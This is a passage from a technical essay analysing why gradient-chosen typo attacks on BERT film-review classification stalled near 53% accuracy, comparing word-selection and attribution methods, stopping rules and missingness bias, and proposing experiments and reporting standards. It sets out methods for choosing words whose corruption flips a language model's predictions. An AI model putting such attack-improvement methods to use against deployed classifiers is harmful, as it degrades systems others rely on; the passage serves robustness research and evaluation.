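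Redundancy can also make gradients go flat. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe two tokens that carry the same information, each with an attention weight of 0.5. If the model loses one of the attention scores, softmax gives its weight to the other token and the output stays the same. They call this *attention self-repair*. For an output $z$, the slope with respect to token $j$'s attention score $a_j$ is

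$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $s_j$ is the token's weight and $g_j$ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. If the tokens with substantial weights all have the same $g$, the differences cancel and the slope is close to zero, even though losing all of those tokens would change the output.

The gradient for the token's embedding need not be zero, because the embedding also affects the information that attention passes on. In the example with two identical tokens, each token's information has a weight of 0.5, so changing that information still changes the output.

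Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they tested, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. The count depends on thresholds they chose, and self-repair could be common but have little effect. Their method for scoring words makes three corrections to the gradient, one of them for self-repair. They tested it on film reviews with five language models, measuring how well it found words whose removal lowers the model's confidence. The full method scored between 0.60 and 0.83, and removing the self-repair correction lowered the score by at most 0.05. Self-repair in attention therefore seems to be a minor source of error in word scores for film reviews, at least to the extent that this correction captures it.

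### What the random typos show

Random selection avoids all three problems because it ignores gradients and doesn't keep choosing the same word. Ten random draws from a 19-word review would reach about eight different words. Random typos continued to do damage, so there were still words worth misspelling, but this doesn't show why the max-grad program failed to misspell them.

The min-grad typos are more informative about flat gradients. If the most important words had often had gradients near zero, min-grad typos would have corrupted them and lowered accuracy sharply, but ten of these typos lowered it by only 9 points. Flat gradients could still have moved some important words to the middle of the ranking, where only random typos would reach them. The min-grad program may also have chosen the same words repeatedly, so its curve could understate the harm. Flat gradients are a more plausible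 problem in question answering, where a single min-grad typo did a lot of damage.

Repeated selection is the best explanation of the plateau because max-grad typos flipped no reviews at all in the last three rounds. If flat gradients or redundancy were the cause, the program would have kept misspelling new words, and a few of those typos should have worked. Redundancy is a likely reason why many reviews damaged in only one or two places did not flip.

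On this account, the procedure is mostly at fault, since a rule against editing a word twice would have prevented the repeats. But if Sun and colleagues are right about what happened, the gradient norm also ranked misspelt words above intact ones whose corruption could still have flipped the prediction. That ranking may accurately reflect fragility, because the output may be very sensitive to small changes in the fragments, but it is a poor guide to which remaining words support the prediction.

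### Comparing the remedies

The remedies address different problems:

| Remedy | Repeated selection | Redundancy | Flat gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never edit a word twice | solves it | helps if the program also ranks again | no help |
| Mix max-grad and random typos | helps | helps | helps |
| Rank again after each edit | no help | solves it in the example above | helps if the edit makes the slope steeper |
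| Integrated gradients | may help | no help without ranking again | solves it in the example above |
| Leave-one-out | should help | no help without ranking again | solves it in the example above |

Integrated gradients and leave-one-out can miss redundant words when run only once. In the example where the model uses only the stronger clue, integrated gradients from zero give "great" a score of 3 and "liked" a score of 0, while leave-one-out gives them 0.5 and 0. Both methods detect "liked" only if the program runs them again after damaging "great".

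If a typo has destroyed a word's evidence, deleting what remains will change little, so leave-one-out should give the word a low score and rank other words above it. Integrated gradients may also rank altered words lower than plain gradients do. They did so in Tuck and Verma's detector for news items that TextFooler had altered, where accuracy was at most 82.3%, compared with 88.7% for plain gradients. That is a drawback in a detector, but it could help a program that needs to move on to words it has not yet misspelt.

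Sun and colleagues recommend mixing max-grad and random typos but report no test of it. In their results, four max-grad typos left accuracy at 54.1%. As a rough projection, if six random typos then flipped the same share of the reviews still classified correctly as in rounds five to ten of the random condition, accuracy would fall to about 32%, compared with 39.3% for ten random typos. The true figure would probably be higher, because reviews still classified correctly after four max-grad typos are likely to be harder to flip.

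Two later experiments ruled out repeated edits, though neither used typos. Zhou and Shah deleted the words of short film reviews one at a time, in an order fixed at the start, and recorded RoBERTa's predictions. The first column of figures shows the average fall in the model's confidence over the whole series of deletions.

| Order of deletion | Average fall in confidence | Flipped by one deletion | Share of words deleted before a flip |
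|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 3.4% | 72.3% |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 16.9% | 39.6% |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 25.0% | 25.2% |

When no word could be chosen twice, choosing by gradient norm still beat random choice overall. In a 19-word review, flipping the prediction would take about ten deletions chosen by gradient norm, or about 14 chosen at random. This supports the view that the procedure caused the plateau, although an average over the whole series of deletions could hide a stretch where random deletion did better.

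The gradient norm was still the weakest of the four scoring methods. Flat gradients may partly explain this, as may the norm's lack of a sign. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out give signed scores, which make it possible to delete the words that support the prediction and keep those that count against it. Beam search had a further advantage because it searched for the order that did best on measures including the first column.

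Yoo and colleagues also allowed each word to change only once, using synonyms and related words. On film reviews, random order never beat gradient order against BERT. On SNLI, in one case, random order succeeded in 82.6% of attacks, compared with 68.4% for gradient order. So barring repeats doesn't guarantee that gradient order will beat random order. One possible reason is that, according to their pseudocode, the search ends as soon as it reaches a word with no permitted replacement. A ranking that often puts such words near the top would then do badly, however well it identified the words the model relies on.

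Ranking words by the effect of deleting each one (leave-one-out) did as well as gradient order or better in 12 of Yoo and colleagues' 15 comparisons. With BERT and the HowNet dictionary, attacks using leave-one-out order succeeded 91.9% of the time on Yelp reviews, compared with 77.6% for gradient order, and 84.8% of the time on SNLI, compared with 68.4%. On film reviews, leave-one-out did slightly worse than gradient order (53.6% compared with 56.6%), while greedy search, which ranks the words again after each edit, reached 78.6%.

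Another of Yoo and colleagues' methods reached 73.6% with a fixed order. It scored each word by combining the effect of hiding it with the effect of its best available replacement. Most of the gain over gradient order therefore seems to have been available without ranking the words again, by considering what the possible replacements would do.

The best evidence for re-ranking comes from long texts. Madsen and colleagues trained models to detect diabetes from health records, which often repeat the same information. When they ranked the tokens only once, masking those with the largest gradients did not clearly hurt performance more than masking random ones. It did when they re-ranked the remaining tokens after each round of masking. Unlike Sun and colleagues, though, they retrained the model each time, and masked tokens could not return to the top of the ranking.

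Integrated gradients have given mixed results on newer models. Edin and colleagues compared them with gradient-times-input on film reviews in seven language models. In five models, integrated gradients were better at finding words whose removal lowered the model's confidence, and in the other two they were worse. Switching to integrated gradients raised the score from 0.04 to 0.38 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.00 for the smallest Qwen model. The comparison didn't include the gradient norm. Integrated gradients also take a lot of computation because they need many backward passes (Madsen and colleagues used 50), and the problem they are meant to fix may have another cause.

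### An experiment on the surviving reviews

The simplest check is to repeat the max-grad attack on BERT and record which word the program selects in each round. If it rarely selected a word it had already misspelt, Sun and colleagues' explanation would be wrong.

A second experiment could start from the roughly 462 reviews that survive seven max-grad typos. Researchers would give each review one more typo, using the same list and the same search every time, but choose the word in six ways:

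- the largest gradient norm among all words, as in the original program
- the largest gradient norm among words without typos
- the same, but with gradients from the original, undamaged review
- the highest integrated-gradients score among words without typos
- the highest leave-one-out score among words without typos
- a random word without a typo

If random typos flipped survivors at the same rate as in the 2020 experiment, the last method would flip about 30 to 45 reviews. If the main problem were repeated selection of the same words, the original rule would flip almost none, and barring misspelt words would make the gradient norm do at least as well as random choice. If the main problem were flat gradients, the gradient norm would still do worse than random choice even with misspelt words barred, while integrated gradients and leave-one-out would do better. If a second clue often preserved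 the prediction, gradients from the damaged review would find more of the right words than gradients from the original.

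## Whether chance accuracy is a floor

Max-grad typos reduced BERT's accuracy to 53.0%, which Sun and colleagues describe as "almost the chance-level accuracy". A classifier can score near 50% without guessing, so this result doesn't show that the typos destroyed everything BERT relied on. Some kinds of edit can push accuracy far below 50%.

### One hundred sentences

Suppose a test set has 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and a classifier labels 47 of the positive and 46 of the negative reviews correctly. Its accuracy is 93%, about the same as BERT's on intact reviews. How far accuracy can fall depends on the kind of edit.

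Masking every word leaves only the length of the text, so the classifier will probably give almost every review the same label. If it labels all 100 reviews "positive", its accuracy is 50%, because it gets all 50 positive reviews right, including three it had got wrong before, and all 50 negative ones wrong.

If someone instead edits each review until the prediction is wrong and then stops, accuracy is the share of reviews the classifier still gets right. A search that succeeds on 40 of the 93 leaves accuracy at 53%, and one that succeeds on all 93 leaves it at 0%. Pruthi and colleagues' exhaustive search had already brought BERT down to 45.8% with one edit per review.

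A third option is to remove only the words that support the correct label. Suppose 60 of the 93 reviews also contain words that support the wrong label. Those words are now the only evidence, so the classifier gets all 60 wrong. The other 33 have no evidence left, so it calls them all positive and gets 17 right. If the seven original errors stay wrong, accuracy is 17%. Choosing words by signed leave-one-out scores lowered RoBERTa's accuracy below its level on fully masked text in the same way.

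| Edit | Positive reviews right | Negative reviews right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 93% |
| Mask everything | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Edit until the prediction flips (40 successes) | 27 | 26 | 53% |
| Remove only supporting words | 17 | 0 | 17% |

The classifiers in the second and third rows differ by three points in overall accuracy, but one has no evidence left to use, while the other still labels 53 reviews correctly from the evidence that remains.

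*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against attacks, includes both limits in its checklist. Heavy distortion should reduce accuracy to chance, while an attack should eventually succeed on every example as its budget grows.

### What the 53.0% counts

As printed, Sun and colleagues' algorithm stops editing a review as soon as BERT misclassifies it. On that reading, the 53.0% accuracy is the share of all reviews, 462 of them, that BERT classified correctly every time the program checked. Max-grad typos flipped BERT's prediction on 348 of the 810 reviews it had first classified correctly, which is 43% of those reviews and 39.9% of the full set.

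This is an inference from the pseudocode, which contains several apparent mistakes, and the real program may have worked differently. The results fit the inference. In all three conditions, accuracy never rises as the number of typos grows, although without a stopping rule an extra typo should sometimes restore a correct prediction. The only rise in the published figures is for a network the program wasn't attacking. When Sun and colleagues tried the typos chosen for BERT on the recurrent network with character information, its accuracy went from 76.3% with four typos to 76.4% with five. The evidence is only suggestive, because that rise is a single sentence and a program that always keeps the most harmful typo would rarely restore a correct prediction anyway.

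Whichever reading is right, 50% was not a floor, because random typos brought accuracy down to 39.3%. If BERT had tossed a coin for each of the 872 reviews, its accuracy would have varied around 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so 39.3% is more than six standard deviations below the accuracy expected from chance.

Under a stopping rule, a guessing classifier's accuracy would keep falling below 50%. If BERT's answer had been a fresh coin toss after every typo, each round would have removed about half of the texts still classified correctly, and accuracy would have fallen from 93% to 46%, 23% and 12%. The flat line at 53% is therefore evidence against that kind of guessing. Accuracy more likely stayed flat because the program kept returning to words it had already misspelt.

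The stopping rule also helps to explain how typos in random words could lower accuracy so much. Suppose the logit for the correct label starts out 2 higher than the logit for the other label. A typo in a word that supports the correct label lowers the gap to −0.5. A second typo, in a word that opposes it, would raise the gap to 1. BERT would label the text with both typos correctly, but the program would already have stopped and counted the review as misclassified.

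### Supporting and opposing words together

Removing only the words that support the prediction requires a signed score, and the gradient norm has no sign. In the earlier example, "superb but slow", the two opposing words have the same gradient norm, but erasing "superb" lowers the output from 2 to −3 and flips the prediction, while erasing "slow" raises it to 5. Erasing both words puts the output at 0, on the decision boundary.

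A max-grad program may therefore misspell words that count against the correct label as well as words that support it. The search over typos only partly corrects for this. If the program has picked "slow", even the most harmful typo on its list may weaken the evidence against the correct label, which makes the review harder to flip. This may have happened to some of the 462 survivors, but Sun and colleagues don't report enough to tell.

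Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, measured the effect of the missing sign. They used an LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. On their scale, random deletion scores 0 and a form of leave-one-out scores 100.

They first deleted the highest-scoring words from sentences the network had classified correctly. The squared gradient norm, which ranks words in the same order as the norm, scored 35, and gradient-times-input scored 66. Then they deleted the lowest-scoring words from sentences the network had misclassified, to see whether this would correct the errors. Gradient-times-input scored 31, but the squared norm scored −18, worse than random deletion.

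The reason is that a word that pushes the prediction strongly toward the wrong label can have a large gradient norm, so it isn't at the bottom of the list. The words at the bottom tend to be ones like "the" that hardly affect the prediction. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) had found the same weakness in a convolutional network that classifies documents.

### What classifiers answer when evidence is missing

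The everything-masked row of the table is based on the assumption that a classifier with no evidence falls back on one class. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found a strong tendency of this kind in image classifiers, which they call *missingness bias*. When they blacked out square patches covering a random half of each photograph, the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

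When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of photographs, the network's predictions changed quickly, even when they removed the least important patches first. The network seemed to be classifying the black squares. This also undermined removal tests of importance scores, in which scores made for the network itself did no better than random ones. After the researchers trained the network on photographs with missing patches, its own scores did better than random ones.

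They also tested a vision transformer, which processes a photograph as a set of patches, much as BERT processes text as tokens. When they left patches out instead of painting them black, the bias largely disappeared. A typo is more like painting a patch black, because it replaces the word with something unfamiliar.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, looked for the bias in a language model as well as in models for images and tables. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice medical questions and replaced up to 90% of the words with a placeholder. To measure the bias, they compared how often the model chose each class before and after the damage:

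$$\sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of damaged ones. In the example with 100 reviews, the classifier labels 51 of the intact reviews positive. If it labels all of them positive after masking, the bias is $\ln(1/0.51)$, or about 0.67. In the edit-until-it-flips row, it still labels 51 reviews positive, so the bias is 0 even though 40 predictions have changed. The measure can therefore separate two cases that have almost the same overall accuracy.

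Llama still showed the bias after Sridhar and colleagues trained it further on questions with about half the words replaced. The measure of bias was 0.17 on one set of questions and 0.15 on another. With four answer options, 0.17 is roughly what would result if one option's share of the answers rose from a quarter to half.

Their own remedy leaves the model unchanged and adds a small linear layer that adjusts its outputs. They train this layer to recover the model's original prediction from its outputs on the damaged input. The layer reduced the bias in all three kinds of data and did not lower accuracy on either intact or damaged input.

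This suggests that accuracy can also fall to 50% while the classifier keeps all the evidence it relied on. Suppose the gap between the logits for "positive" and "negative" is 3 for every positive review and −3 for every negative one. If misspellings lower every gap by 4, the gaps become −1 and −7, and the classifier calls every review negative. Accuracy is then 50%, but moving the cutoff from 0 to −4 would bring it back to 100%.

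The class a model falls back on may not be the most common one. In BoolQ, a yes-or-no question dataset, the more common answer is correct 62% of the time, so a model that always fell back on the other answer would score 38%. On fully masked text, Madsen and colleagues' ordinary RoBERTa did worse than a baseline that always gives the most common label, which can only happen if a model often gives less common labels.

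A default class can also make damage look ineffective, because the classifier still labels examples of that class correctly after they are damaged. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that tests which damage the highest-scoring parts of an input can work well for one class and barely affect another. They suspect that networks learn to associate some replacement values, such as zero, with particular classes. They studied time series, not text, but they cite an earlier result that resembles the plateau in the typo experiment. In most of that earlier study's datasets, none of 16 ways of damaging the input changed more than about 60% of the predictions.

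### Which way the reviews flipped

Most of the 53.0% could come from BERT defaulting to one class. The 872 reviews split about 51% to 49%, or roughly 445 to 427, so all 348 max-grad flips could have come from either class alone. In that case, if BERT's original errors were spread evenly, its accuracy would be about 93% on one class and 11% to 15% on the other. Its accuracy could equally be about 53% on both.

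The random typos flipped about 467 reviews on average, more than either class contains. Some reviews of each class must therefore have flipped, which a single default class can't explain.

The min-grad typos also count against a simple version of the default-class explanation, in which any misspelling pushes BERT towards one label. If that were true, ten typos should have flipped most predictions for the other class, but they lowered accuracy by only 9 points. But the program may have put several of the ten in the same word, and misspelling an important word may push the prediction in a way that misspelling "the" does not.

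Accuracy for each class would show whether the typos changed predictions mainly in one direction. It would also help to compare the probabilities of being positive that BERT gives to positive and negative reviews after the edits. These should be about the same if the typos erased the evidence, and far apart if the remaining words still contain usable evidence. High confidence alone would be weak evidence that usable words remain, because models can be very confident about a question cut down to one meaningless word.

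The researchers could also let the program continue after the first error and record BERT's label for the final text. If accuracy on those texts were well above 53.0%, much of the published drop would be due to the stopping rule. They could also choose a new cutoff on a separate set of reviews and see how much accuracy returns.

### How to report a collapse

A report of such a collapse should give the class balance, the accuracy for each class, and the accuracy on fully masked text. "Near chance" accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what the model predicts when the text gives it no information.

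It should also say whether the program stopped at the first error. If it did, the natural figure to report is the share of originally correct predictions that flipped, which has no floor at 50%.

The random baseline needs the same search and stopping rule as the gradient-based attack, so that only the choice of word differs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises checking that random noise succeeds less often than a gradient-based attack. The typo experiment fails a similar check from the seventh typo on, which suggests that its search is weak.

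The same guide recommends scoring a set of attacks example by example, counting each example as lost if any attack succeeds on it. The published averages aren't enough to calculate this score, because the share of reviews that survived both max-grad and random typos could be anywhere from zero to 39.3%, depending on how much the two groups of survivors overlap.

If the program followed its printed stopping rule, the 2020 result could be reported this way: "Within ten rounds, max-grad typos flipped 43% of the reviews that BERT initially classified correctly, and random typos flipped 58%. We stopped editing each review once BERT misclassified it. The more common class makes up 51% of the reviews." This report would still lack the accuracy for each class and on fully masked reviews.
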